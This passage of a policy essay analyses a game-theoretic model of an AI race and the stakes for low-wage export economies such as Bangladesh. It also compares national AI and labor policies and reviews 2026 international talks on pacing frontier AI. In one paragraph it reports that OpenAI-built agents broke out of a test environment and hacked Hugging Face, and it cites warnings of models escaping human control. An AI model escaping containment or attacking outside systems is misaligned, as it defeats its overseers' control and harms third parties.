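- s is the chance that the state's own superintelligence is safe, which is 0.85 if it races and 1 if it pauses.
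- r is the same chance for its rival.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C is the cost of catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

A state's chance of winning also depends on its lead and on σ (sigma), which measures how uncertain the technology is. If two states are evenly matched, with σ at 0.1 and W at 1, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The paper's formulas then give how harmful a catastrophe would have to be for a state to prefer pausing.

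| Evenly matched states | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk, not 15% | C above 2.9 | C above 5.2 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A state that considers human extinction more than nine times as bad as winning is good should therefore pause even if the other does not.

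Unequal states behave differently. A leader with an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice will pause once C exceeds 1.4, even if its rival races. The rival keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, because a pause by the leader is its best opportunity to catch up.

The argument shows that racing isn't always in a state's interest, but it doesn't show that the United States and China would stop now. The 15% is a judgment based on surveys in which 38 to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The model assumes that pausing removes all risk and that a pausing state can still get superintelligence first, which makes pausing look better than it is. It also has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium.

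They believe governments are becoming more afraid of losing control, and point to opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues say the American government has since promised to remove regulation to win the race.

### Countries outside the race

The model is about states that could win. Bangladesh can't, so at best it gets the loser's payoff, 1 − W. A race gives it that payoff only 85% of the time and a catastrophe otherwise. A moratorium is therefore better for Bangladesh by

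0.15 × (1 − W + C)

which is positive for any C above zero. If W is 0.7 and C is 1, Bangladesh gets 0.3 from a moratorium and 0.105 from a race. A country outside the race has a stronger interest in a moratorium than the racers do, since it bears the same risk without any chance of winning.

The formula leaves out the benefits of getting superintelligence sooner. In this example, Bangladesh would prefer faster AI only if those benefits were worth more than 0.195 to it, about two thirds of everything it gets from a safe outcome. With a 5% risk, the threshold falls to 0.065. Outsiders therefore also have an interest in a moratorium, unless they expect very large gains from speed or think the risk is small.

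A country can have an interest in the pace of AI without having influence over it. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that countries without the means to compete are left with a "Vassal's Wager", in which they ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins. It proposes that they form a coalition to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Hardware suppliers would matter most in such a coalition because they could withhold their products. They would also have the most to lose from joining, since they would give up orders and anger the United States. Forethought proposes that the same countries instead use this leverage to get a share of the winner's gains.

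### Should poor countries leave the worry to rich ones?

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, thinks these worries are a distraction for poor countries. In the foreword to the bank's 2026 report on AI, he writes that they should "leave it to the rich world to agonize" over whether AI will doom humanity, and ask instead whether they will again arrive late to a technological revolution. When the Industrial Revolution began, Britain was about four times richer per person than India, and by the end of the 20th century it was ten times richer. Even in the bank's worst-case estimates, AI raises growth in developing economies above its weak average in the early 2020s.

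Gill is right that countries lose out when they delay adopting useful tools. In Bangladesh, AI that reads medical images has allowed clinics to screen 40% more patients a day for eye damage from diabetes. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved small farmers as much as $560 each. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports that Gill also warned in June that poor countries without the right conditions could fall further behind.

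But his history supports two readings. India adopted machines late, and it also lost foreign and domestic customers for its handwoven cloth to British mills. Other countries' machines contributed to the gap, and faster progress at the frontier could likewise take customers from Bangladesh's shirt makers. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* lists dependence on labor-intensive, export-led growth among the weaknesses that would make powerful AI especially harmful to poorer countries.

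The gains could also be real without changing a country's growth rate. Rethink Priorities compares them to M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile money service, which reduced poverty and helped families through bad times but seems to have done much less for the productivity of the whole economy.

Gill's advice is mostly about the pace of AI adoption, while the question of whether AI could doom humanity is about the pace of frontier development. The tools he praises don't require superintelligence and would keep working if frontier development were paused, so a government could follow all of his advice on adoption and still vote for a moratorium.

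If his gains did depend on a race, they would be hard to justify at the risk that Roussel and colleagues assume. Growing 0.8 points faster for ten years leaves a country about 8% richer. On income alone, that gain would justify accepting up to about a 7% risk of losing everything. A 15% risk is too high, but a 5% risk, roughly the median that Roussel and colleagues report for human extinction, would be acceptable if lives counted for no more than incomes.

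The better defense of Gill's position is that a poor country's ministers have little time and no say over frontier AI development, so they should focus on clinics and power lines. That holds for a country acting alone, but backing a slowdown proposal that others have drafted takes far less effort. The main drawback would be giving up later improvements in diagnosis, teaching and farming that only stronger models could bring.

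## What national AI strategies say about factories, jobs and speed

Judging by their exports, Bangladesh should want its factories to adopt better tools quickly while sewing robots improve slowly, and China should want robots in its own plants as fast as its workers can adjust. The best evidence of whether those governments see their interests this way is in their plans, laws and budgets.

Vietnam, India, Mexico and Cambodia belong in the same comparison. Cambodia is a low-wage country that depends mainly on sewing clothes, shoes and bags. The comparison covers whether each government treats cheap labor as an advantage at risk, pays for robots or AI in factories, protects or retrains workers who lose their jobs, and has rules that slow the development or use of AI.

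| | Cheap labor at risk? | Money for robots or AI in factories? | Help for displaced workers? | Anything that slows AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Not named among its strengths, though "abundant human resources" are | Yes, with adoption targets | Training, insurance, a suggested notice period | Advice to go carefully in labor-intensive industries |
| Vietnam | Implied by a target for high-tech exports | Yes | Retraining paid from unemployment insurance | Checks on high-risk AI |
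| India | Yes, in the Economic Survey | Some, through subsidies for output | Wage subsidies and a small retraining payment | A proposal to match AI to the labor market; permits for large layoffs |
| Bangladesh | Yes, in a government study | Cheap loans and low duties on machines | Very little | Only severance pay |
| Mexico | No, and the government is raising wages | Tax breaks | High severance pay, a tax break for training | Court approval if the union doesn't agree |
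| Cambodia | Yes, in its industrial policy | Tax breaks | Training for poor young people | A minister can delay mass layoffs |

No entry in the last column limits how capable the most advanced AI may become. Apart from Vietnam's checks, the entries concern how fast employers bring in machines, and most of the legally binding ones come from labor codes written before ChatGPT's release.

These texts differ in how binding they are. A cabinet opinion in China or a party resolution in Vietnam sets goals for officials, whose careers can depend on meeting them, but a laid-off worker can't enforce it in court. India's Economic Survey is the analysis of the government's chief economic adviser and binds nobody. Labor codes legally bind employers, though they may not always be enforced.

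### China: targets for adoption and advice to be careful

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), ordered all levels of government to spread AI through industry, services and daily life under its AI Plus initiative. The council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The devices include phones, cars, home appliances and robots, so China could meet the 2030 target mostly through phones, without adding factory robots.

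The cabinet wants factories to use AI in design, testing, production and after-sales service, but it set no percentage target for them. Ministries then set narrower goals in *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They want 1,000 companies to serve as examples for others, and three to five general-purpose AI models in deep use across manufacturing. Local governments have adopted the national targets. Chongqing, where the carmaker Chang'an has its highly automated plant, repeats the 90% goal in 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) and adds a target of more than 250 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2030.

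China's legislature, the National People's Congress, adopted the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 on March 12, 2026, according to China Briefing. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government commits to keeping manufacturing's share of the economy "at an appropriate level" and wants to expand the supply of quality goods from light industry and textiles. Bangladesh and Cambodia therefore can't count on China to leave these industries to them, although the flying-geese pattern predicts that it would.

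One target in the plan helps explain why China wants robots. The government expects output per worker to grow faster than the economy, which is possible only if the number of workers falls. In 2025 the economy grew by 5% and output per worker by 6.1%, which implies about 1% fewer people at work. The plan lists the population's changing age structure among China's challenges. When a workforce is shrinking, machines replace workers who have retired as well as workers who would like to stay.

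The plan also sets a ceiling of 5.5% for urban unemployment. This ceiling and the productivity goal are "anticipatory", meaning that the government expects these results, while the target for years of schooling is binding. The government wants faster AI adoption and faster progress at the frontier. It plans to install AI in factories and promises to commercialize humanoid robots faster, but it promises only to explore routes to general AI.

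The warnings about jobs came a few months later, in June, when the State Council published a separate employment plan for the same five years. Zhang and Woo of Reuters report that it promises to stabilize jobs in light manufacturing, textiles, foreign trade and construction. The state will also track how AI creates and destroys jobs. The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs a national priority* (2026) calls this tracking a political hedge behind the AI build-out.

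In October 2026 the General Office of the State Council (2026) went further with its Document 29, on AI and employment. It tells officials to manage prudently the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labor-intensive industries, and to limit the shock to workers as far as possible. Of all the texts compared here, it comes closest to an official request for slower adoption. It contains three more specific measures:

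- Employers should explore an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them find other work.
- When officials review AI projects that need market-access approval and could cost many jobs, they should assess the risk to employment at the same time.
- Local governments should add AI to their emergency plans for mass unemployment.

Document 29 also tells officials to put AI first into dangerous jobs and jobs that employers can't fill. Its call for caution in labor-intensive work applies to clothing factories, but Chinese clothing firms say they are 20–30% short of workers. An official in Ningbo could therefore cite the document either to delay a line of sewing robots or to approve it.

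The official probably has more reason to approve it, because the adoption target has a number and a deadline and the call for caution has neither. In a legal commentary, *人工智能就业风险审查*, 张 (2026) points out that the document doesn't define a large shock to employment, explain how to measure one or set penalties. 张 expects ministries and provinces to turn the job-risk assessment into a working requirement within a year or two.

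### Chinese courts and the coming AI law

Chinese judges and arbitrators have been firmer than the cabinet. 张 describes three cases in which they ruled that an employer can't dismiss someone simply because AI now does the work. In one, a financial technology company in Hangzhou paid a man named Zhou 25,000 yuan a month to check the quality of AI models' output. It moved him to an ordinary job at 15,000 yuan, and dismissed him when they couldn't agree. Chinese labor law lets an employer end a contract after a major change in "objective circumstances". The court held that bringing in AI was the company's own business decision and so didn't count as such a change. It awarded Zhou more than 260,000 yuan, over ten months of his old pay.

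A company in Guangzhou replaced a graphic designer with AI drawing software. It lost the dispute over the dismissal because it still employed other designers and had neither trained the dismissed one to work with AI nor looked for another post for them. In a similar case in Beijing, arbitrators ruled in favor of a worker who had collected map data.

All three people had office jobs. The reasoning would cover a sewing worker too, but 张 describes an easy way around it. An employer can blame poor performance or a reorganization, and the court then mostly checks whether the company followed the right procedure. If three people with AI can do the work of ten, the job still exists, and the employer can let seven people go one at a time, citing other reasons. Companies that admit they are replacing people with AI are therefore the most likely to lose in court. Zhou won, but went more than a year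 without finding a comparable job.

Large-scale retraining also prepares more people than there are jobs. The online retailer JD.com plans to send 700,000 delivery and warehouse workers to vocational schools to learn robot maintenance, but it is likely to need only about 10,000 maintenance workers, or one for every 70 people it trains. The national employment plan sets a modest target of 10 million subsidized training places a year. The labor ministry had already provided more than 11 million in 2025, according to Huanqiu (2026).

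China still had no national AI law when its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, held a press conference on November 3, 2026. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the agency, said the country would speed up work on a comprehensive one. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules covering AI systems from development to use.

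Such standards could slow development if they are strict, but most of what Wang described would make adoption easier. According to *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (周, 2026), the agency wants transition periods before new rules apply and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test AI under supervision with more room for mistakes. It also wants developers to disclose risks and report accidents. On jobs, Wang promised closer monitoring and a social insurance system better suited to new forms of work.

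The agency's order of priorities spares factory workers for now. 祝 (2026) reports in *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措* that AI Plus projects are to begin with dangerous, dirty and tiring work such as mining, work at heights and disaster relief. Few people would fight to keep those jobs. But the agency is also building test centers where manufacturers can try AI, which will lower the cost of using it on ordinary production lines.

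### India and the speed of adoption

India's government has addressed most directly how fast a country with many workers should adopt AI. Its Economic Survey for 2025–26, written by the chief economic adviser's team and presented to parliament by the finance ministry in January 2026, proposed an AI Economic Council. The council would match the speed of AI deployment to the state of the labor market and to how quickly schools and training centers can prepare people. Because India has little capital and plenty of labor, the Survey favors small, specialized AI tools that help workers over expensive systems that replace them. The previous year's Survey had warned that if companies introduced AI carelessly, the state might have to tax the profits from replacing labor.

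India's information technology ministry takes a different view. Its voluntary AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 include the principle of "innovation over restraint" and rely on existing laws instead of a new AI law. The two ministries are partly addressing different questions, because the guidelines deal mainly with harms such as fraud and discrimination, and the Survey with jobs. Still, if the proposed council recommended slowing deployment, it would be asking for restraint, which the guidelines rank below innovation.

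India's cabinet has approved almost ten times as much money for hiring incentives as for its national AI program. It approved 103.7 billion rupees over five years (about $1.2 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission, which buys computing power and supports Indian models, and 994 billion rupees for a program that pays employers and first-time workers when companies hire. AI spending has also been slow. The government budgeted 20 billion rupees for the mission in 2025–26, cut that to about 8 billion during the year, and budgeted 10 billion for 2026–27.

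The hiring program works against automation. An employer who takes on an additional worker at 13,000 rupees a month receives 2,000 rupees a month, for two years in most industries and four in manufacturing. That lowers the employer's wage cost by about 15%. In the invented shirt example, the same reduction would lower employers' wage cost from $1.20 an hour to $1.02. If better robots pushed the break-even wage down to $1.10, the country would keep its orders during the subsidy but lose them when it ended.

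India's larger subsidies for factories work in the opposite direction, because the government pays factories for extra output. A phone plant gets the same subsidy whether people or robots do the assembly. The government planned about $23 billion in these subsidies and had paid out roughly $1.7 billion by late 2024.

### Vietnam's fear of staying an assembler

The Politburo, which leads Vietnam's Communist Party, adopted Resolution 57 on December 22, 2024. Its targets for 2030 include ranking among Southeast Asia's top three countries for AI research and raising high-tech products to at least 50% of goods exports. The second target implies that Vietnam can't rely on cheap sewing and assembly for much longer. But it is a weak test of progress, because a phone counts as a high-tech export even if workers in Vietnam only assemble imported parts. The country could therefore reach 50% without earning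 much more from each phone.

The party also wants at least 3% of the state budget to go to science, innovation and digital technology. The National Assembly approved spending of about 3,160 trillion dong for 2026, so 3% would be about 95 trillion dong, or $3.6 billion. That sum has to cover university laboratories and online government services as well as AI, so it is unclear how much will reach factories. The money for chips is easier to trace. In February 2025 the assembly offered to pay up to 30% of the cost of Vietnam's first chip-making plant, with a limit of 10 trillion dong (about $385 million).

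Vietnam is also one of the first countries in Asia with a general AI law. The assembly passed it on December 10, 2025, and it took effect on March 1, 2026. Developers must have high-risk systems checked before anyone uses them, and most systems already in use have a year to comply. The law will probably affect banks and hospitals much more than clothing factories, since software that lines up pieces of cloth is unlikely to count as high-risk.

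Vietnam takes nearly the opposite position on dismissals to the Chinese courts. Its labor code allows employers to cut jobs because of new technology, but they must draw up a plan for the affected workers, give 30 days' notice and pay an allowance. Since January 2026, the unemployment insurance fund can also help employers pay for retraining when they change their technology. An exporting country competing with Chinese robots might well choose this combination, because it lets factories automate and shares the cost of retraining.

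### Bangladesh and Cambodia

In the late 2010s, a digital program run from the Bangladeshi prime minister's office estimated that automation could eliminate 2.7 million garment industry jobs by 2041. Bangladesh's first AI strategy, for 2019 to 2024, listed manufacturing among its priorities, and in early 2026 the government published a draft AI policy for the years to 2030.

Bangladesh's policies for factories mostly help them buy machines. Exporters pay a duty of about 1% on imported machinery, and in 2021 the central bank set up a fund of 10 billion taka (about $80 million today) for low-interest loans to exporters that modernize. These policies fit a low-wage assembly economy's interest in faster adoption at home. But the fund comes to about $20 for each of the country's four million garment workers, which wouldn't go far toward new sewing equipment.

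Workers get even less. Garment exporters pay 0.03% of their export earnings into a welfare fund that mostly covers deaths, injuries and illness. On exports of $39 billion, that is about $12 million a year, or $3 per worker. The European Union and Germany also financed a scheme, begun in 2020, that offered laid-off workers 3,000 taka a month for three months, a little over a third of the garment industry's minimum wage at the time. It spent only a small part of its money, partly because factories had to name the workers they had laid off.

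The garment manufacturers' association wants $100 billion of exports by 2030, a goal that assumes automation won't shrink the industry. Reaching it would take growth of 21% a year from 2025 and, if output per worker stayed the same, about ten million workers. The industry can only come near the goal if output per worker rises a great deal, in which case the growth might not create many new jobs.

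In its industrial policy for 2015 to 2025, Cambodia set out to move from labor-intensive to skill-based industry, acknowledging that it could not rely on low wages forever. It still depends on garments, shoes and travel bags. Its current strategy for those industries, which runs to 2027, aims for better-trained workers and more valuable products. The government's draft AI strategy, published in 2025, also makes training a priority.

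Under Cambodia's investment law, a qualifying company can deduct from its taxable income 150% of what it spends on upgrading its production line and on vocational training. The government also offers free courses, with a monthly allowance, to 1.5 million young people from poor households. The program reaches people before they enter a factory and does little for a 40-year-old who has sewn for 20 years. The labor minister can delay planned mass layoffs by 30 days, and then by another 30.

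### Mexico: higher wages and cheaper machines

Mexico's policy for export factories is in an industrial program, Plan México, rather than an AI strategy. President Claudia Sheinbaum presented the plan in January 2025, and it promises 1.5 million additional jobs in advanced manufacturing and other strategic sectors. The government raised the daily minimum wage from 88 pesos in 2018 to 315 in 2026, more than doubling it after inflation, so it isn't trying to keep labor cheap.

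In the invented shirt example, doubling pay from $1.20 to $2.40 an hour would raise it well above the break-even wage of $1.80, unless workers sewed much faster. Most export factories already paid more than the minimum, so their wage bills have risen by less. But higher pay makes robots more attractive in Mexico's own plants too.

The tax rules reinforce this. A decree of January 2025 lets companies write off new equipment much faster and deduct an extra 25% of any increase in their training costs. The government limited total tax relief to 30 billion pesos through 2030, with 28.5 billion for equipment and 1.5 billion for training and innovation.

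Mexico's labor law, though, contains the strongest brake on automation of the six countries. If new machinery leads to job cuts and the employer can't reach an agreement with the workers' side, a labor court has to approve the cuts. Each dismissed worker then receives four months' pay plus 20 days' pay for every year of service. The rule is decades old, so it wasn't a response to AI. It gives unions a say over robots, but a weak or employer-friendly union can agree to the cuts.

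### Are these plans ambitions or interests?

One objection to comparing AI strategies with economic interests is that the strategies are partly promotional. Governments write them with investors, donors and voters in mind, and they borrow from one another. Nearly every country wants to be a regional leader. A target such as 90% adoption is therefore weak evidence of what a country would gain or lose.

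This objection is good against the targets but weaker against rules that cost somebody money, such as the requirement that an employer who replaces a worker with a machine pay severance. The amounts below are for a worker with five years of service and exclude notice pay and benefits due to anyone who leaves.

| | Employer's payment for a worker with five years of service |
|---|---|
| Mexico | About 7 months' pay |
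| China | 5 months' pay, or 10 if the dismissal was unlawful |
| Bangladesh | About 5 months' pay |
| India | About 3 months' pay, including half a month for retraining |
| Vietnam | 2 months' pay if unemployment insurance covered all five years |
| Cambodia | Little, because employers pay seniority money every year anyway |

Aini, a Chinese sewing robot, costs 308,000 yuan. If it replaces two and a half workers who each earn 5,126 yuan a month, severance of about 64,000 yuan would add 21% to that cost and lengthen the payback period from two years to 2.4. If a court found the dismissals unlawful, the payback period would be 2.8 years.

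China's tax law has the opposite effect, but a weaker one. Until the end of 2027, companies can deduct in the first year the full price of equipment costing up to 5 million yuan. At a 25% tax rate and 5% interest, deducting Aini's price at once instead of over ten years is worth about 14,000 yuan, less than 5% of the price. Chinese law as a whole therefore slows the adoption of robots when workers would rather stay. When workers have already quit, the company owes no severance, so only the tax break affects its decision. The result is close to the order of priorities in Document 29, although nobody designed the two laws for that purpose.

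The same severance rule hardly matters in Bangladesh. If a sewing worker costs 1,000 yuan a month, as assumed earlier, five months' pay for two and a half workers is 12,500 yuan, or 4% of the robot's price. Low wages protect those jobs far better than the law does, but only until an automated factory abroad can undercut Bangladeshi factories.

Caixin headlines from October 2026 report that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan has begun to invest, and that 800 billion yuan of policy lending, with the digital economy and AI among its priorities, has been completed. Neither figure shows how much went into factories, but together they suggest that China's support for AI goes well beyond its strategy papers. India's budget gives hiring subsidies almost ten times as much as AI, which points to a different priority from the one in the AI mission's publicity.

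Spending and laws can also be misleading evidence of a government's priorities. A poor government may care about displaced workers but have no money to help them, so Bangladesh's $3 per worker partly reflects its poverty. Low duties on machinery benefit factory owners, and garment manufacturers have long held seats in Bangladesh's parliament, so the duties may reflect their interests more than those of garment workers. An old law is also weak evidence of what a government thinks about AI today.

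Recent changes to the law are better evidence. India's new labor code, in force since November 2025, requires government permission for layoffs only at firms with 300 or more workers, up from 100 under the previous national law. That makes it easier for mid-sized factories to automate, and it took effect the same year that the finance ministry's economists worried about automating too fast. China has moved toward caution through its courts and Document 29 while keeping its adoption targets, as one would expect of a large exporter that gains from robots and has begun to notice the workers they displace.

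## What export economies ask for in international talks on AI

Domestic plans and laws can change how fast a country's own factories adopt AI, but few governments can change the pace of frontier AI development on their own. A government that wants a different pace has to persuade others, so its ministers' speeches abroad are the main record of what it wants. Speeches are weaker evidence than severance laws because a government gives up less by making them.

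There were many international talks on AI in 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 statements in the United Nations (UN) General Assembly's September debate mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. A later UN figure, reported in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), is 135.

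The developing countries' joint position came first. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that speaks together with China at the UN, presented it in Geneva in July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Uruguay's delegation, speaking for the group, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for four things:

- permanent support for universities, regulators and research centers, including technology transfer
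- voluntary financing to build up AI capacity in developing countries
- a Dialogue that arranges partnerships as well as debates
- closer coordination among the UN's own AI bodies

Bangladesh, Cambodia, Vietnam, India and Pakistan belong to the group. Its statement has more than ten references to "capacity" and none to jobs, workers, trade or the speed of AI development. Its closest reference to factories is a hope that AI can contribute to economic diversification.

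### Proposals to slow or control frontier AI

By September the debate had turned to the speed of AI development. In July a large group of AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then called on developers to slow down, or "pace the frontier". According to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk said they backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

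Governments outside the AI race had reason to be wary of proposals to slow it, because the proposals came from the people leading it. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies and their home governments can slow it down.

Finland and Norway offered a government-led proposal on September 21. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release a model, and governments to agree on common standards and report serious incidents to one another. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

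The leaders warn that AI development could outpace oversight but do not ask anyone to slow down. A threshold could lead to a pause later if states meeting under such an institution agreed on one.

The signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission. Fifteen of the 20 are high-income countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The others are Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and Moldova. China, Vietnam, India, Bangladesh, Mexico and Cambodia had no signatories at the launch, but the call remains open to new supporters.

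On November 9, nine governments and nine companies went into more detail in Paris. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised to build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. The nine governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. None of these countries lives mainly from low-wage assembly, and Google and Meta were not among the companies.

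The United States has refused to accept any international authority over AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at a summit in Delhi in February, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. In September he told the UN Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The US did sign the Delhi summit's voluntary declaration, and it has a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. It seems willing to make promises and bilateral deals, but not to give an international body power over American companies. This is a problem for exporters who want the UN to influence the pace of frontier AI development, because most of the leading companies are American.

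### Pakistan's condition

Pakistan gave the most direct answer to the pacing proposal. Its deputy prime minister and foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on September 23 that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He was speaking at the council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Dar also said Pakistan takes the calls for pacing seriously, though his remark sounds like a rejection when quoted alone. According to the fuller account in Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he argued that humans must keep control over the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities. He objected to an arrangement in which a few set the pace and restrictions hold everyone else back, which could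 make safety a pretext for keeping technology from poorer countries. He said a handful of companies or capitals can't decide how to manage the risk of uncontrolled AI, since everyone bears it, and he wanted the decisions made in UN forums open to all countries.

Whether Dar's fear comes true depends on how a slowdown is designed. Suppose the best AI model scores 100 on some scale and the best one that Pakistani firms can use scores 60. If a rule stops everyone at 100, Pakistan can catch up. If governments instead limit who may buy advanced chips, the frontier would also slow, but the leaders might still rise slowly to 110 while Pakistan stays at 60, widening the gap from 40 to 50.

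Textiles and clothing make up more than half of Pakistan's goods exports, so Pakistan would benefit from a ceiling on AI that applied to everyone. The ceiling would delay better sewing robots while Pakistani firms caught up with the AI that already exists.

### Bangladesh, India, Nigeria and South Korea

In September, Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, warned against letting "today's digital divide" become an AI divide, and asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access to modern technology. He did not ask for slower AI, although sewing robots threaten Bangladesh as much as any country.

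India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to build its own models and deploy them according to its own priorities. The finance ministry's economists had proposed matching the speed of AI deployment to the labor market, but Jaishankar does not mention speed in the passage that Jahangir and Hendrix quote from his speech. In February India had signed a declaration with the United States in favor of an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

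Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," and listed health care, education, farming and economic productivity as things AI could improve. Nigeria mostly exports oil, so it has few export factories to lose to automation.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which AI would improve health care, social security, labor, housing and culture for everyone, and a Global AI Hub so that no country misses out. Of these governments, South Korea's came closest to addressing work, but it treated work as something AI could improve. South Korea sells memory chips to the AI industry, so it has an obvious interest in more people using AI, and Lee's proposal fits that interest.

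### What China says about control and cooperation

China disagreed with the United States at the UN Security Council and called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). It is also setting up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025 and which counts Pakistan as a founding member. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, see this as part of an ambition to build an alternative to existing AI institutions.

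Such an organization offers poorer countries technology without asking anyone to slow down. For Bangladesh, though, the supplier would be China, its biggest rival in clothing, whose factories are buying the sewing robots. Cheap Chinese machines could help Bangladeshi factories, but they could also leave them dependent on a competitor for parts, software and repairs.

China's worries about frontier AI have become more explicit. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, ran an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it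 the strongest language on this risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

An essay in a party journal isn't a negotiating position, but this one fits China's mixed interest, as an exporter, in better factory robots soon and a less dangerous race to general AI.

### The November summit in Barbados

Barbados and the UN hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on November 23. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued there that safety and inclusion can't be separated, because a country can't protect its people if it doesn't understand AI systems and can't regulate them.

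The talks led to the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed giving countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

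UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. But allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that he leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press them to reach an agreement.

The Bridgetown Call to Action combined safety and access in one package, which brings it closer to Dar's position than the company leaders' proposal was. But it is not binding, and its requests for computing power and investment are much more specific than its request for control.

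### The committee vote of November 25

Two days later, the General Assembly's committee on economic and development questions approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft presents the UN as a forum for governments to discuss how civilian AI might help poorer countries develop, and it deals with support for the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. None of these provisions would speed up or slow down frontier AI.

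In EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the reasons governments gave for their positions on the draft had little to do with the pace of AI. The United States complained that the draft favored particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it would prejudge a separate UN process on digital policy. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. On the other side, Cuba said developing countries needed a real role in making the rules.

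Norway and the United States both voted against the draft, although Norway had joined Finland in launching the call for control of frontier models and the United States rejects international control. The vote therefore can't measure support for pacing.

The vote shows that developing countries were divided. Mexico voted in favor, and Russia presumably did too, but neither belongs to the Group of 77. So at most 77 of the group's more than 130 members voted yes, and over 50 did not. On the same day, a draft on trade and development got 134 votes. Zambia said it abstained because funding had not been secured for poorer countries to take part in the second Global Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027.

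### Do positions follow exports?

If governments argued from their export interests, low-wage assemblers would ask for slower frontier development and suppliers of AI hardware would resist it.

| Country | Important exports | Frontier pace that would suit those exports | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Clothing | Slower | Wants technology, skills and affordable access |
| Pakistan | Textiles, clothing | Slower | Open to pacing if all countries help to decide |
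| Türkiye | Cars, clothing | Probably slower | Signed the call for control, wants a UN convention |
| India | Software services, medicines, phones | Mixed | Wants each country free to build its own models |
| South Korea | Chips, cars, ships | Faster | Wants AI's benefits shared worldwide |
| Singapore | Chips, other electronics | Faster | Signed the call for control |
| China | Electronics, machinery, clothing | Faster for robots, unclear for general AI | Wants shared governance and is founding its own organization |

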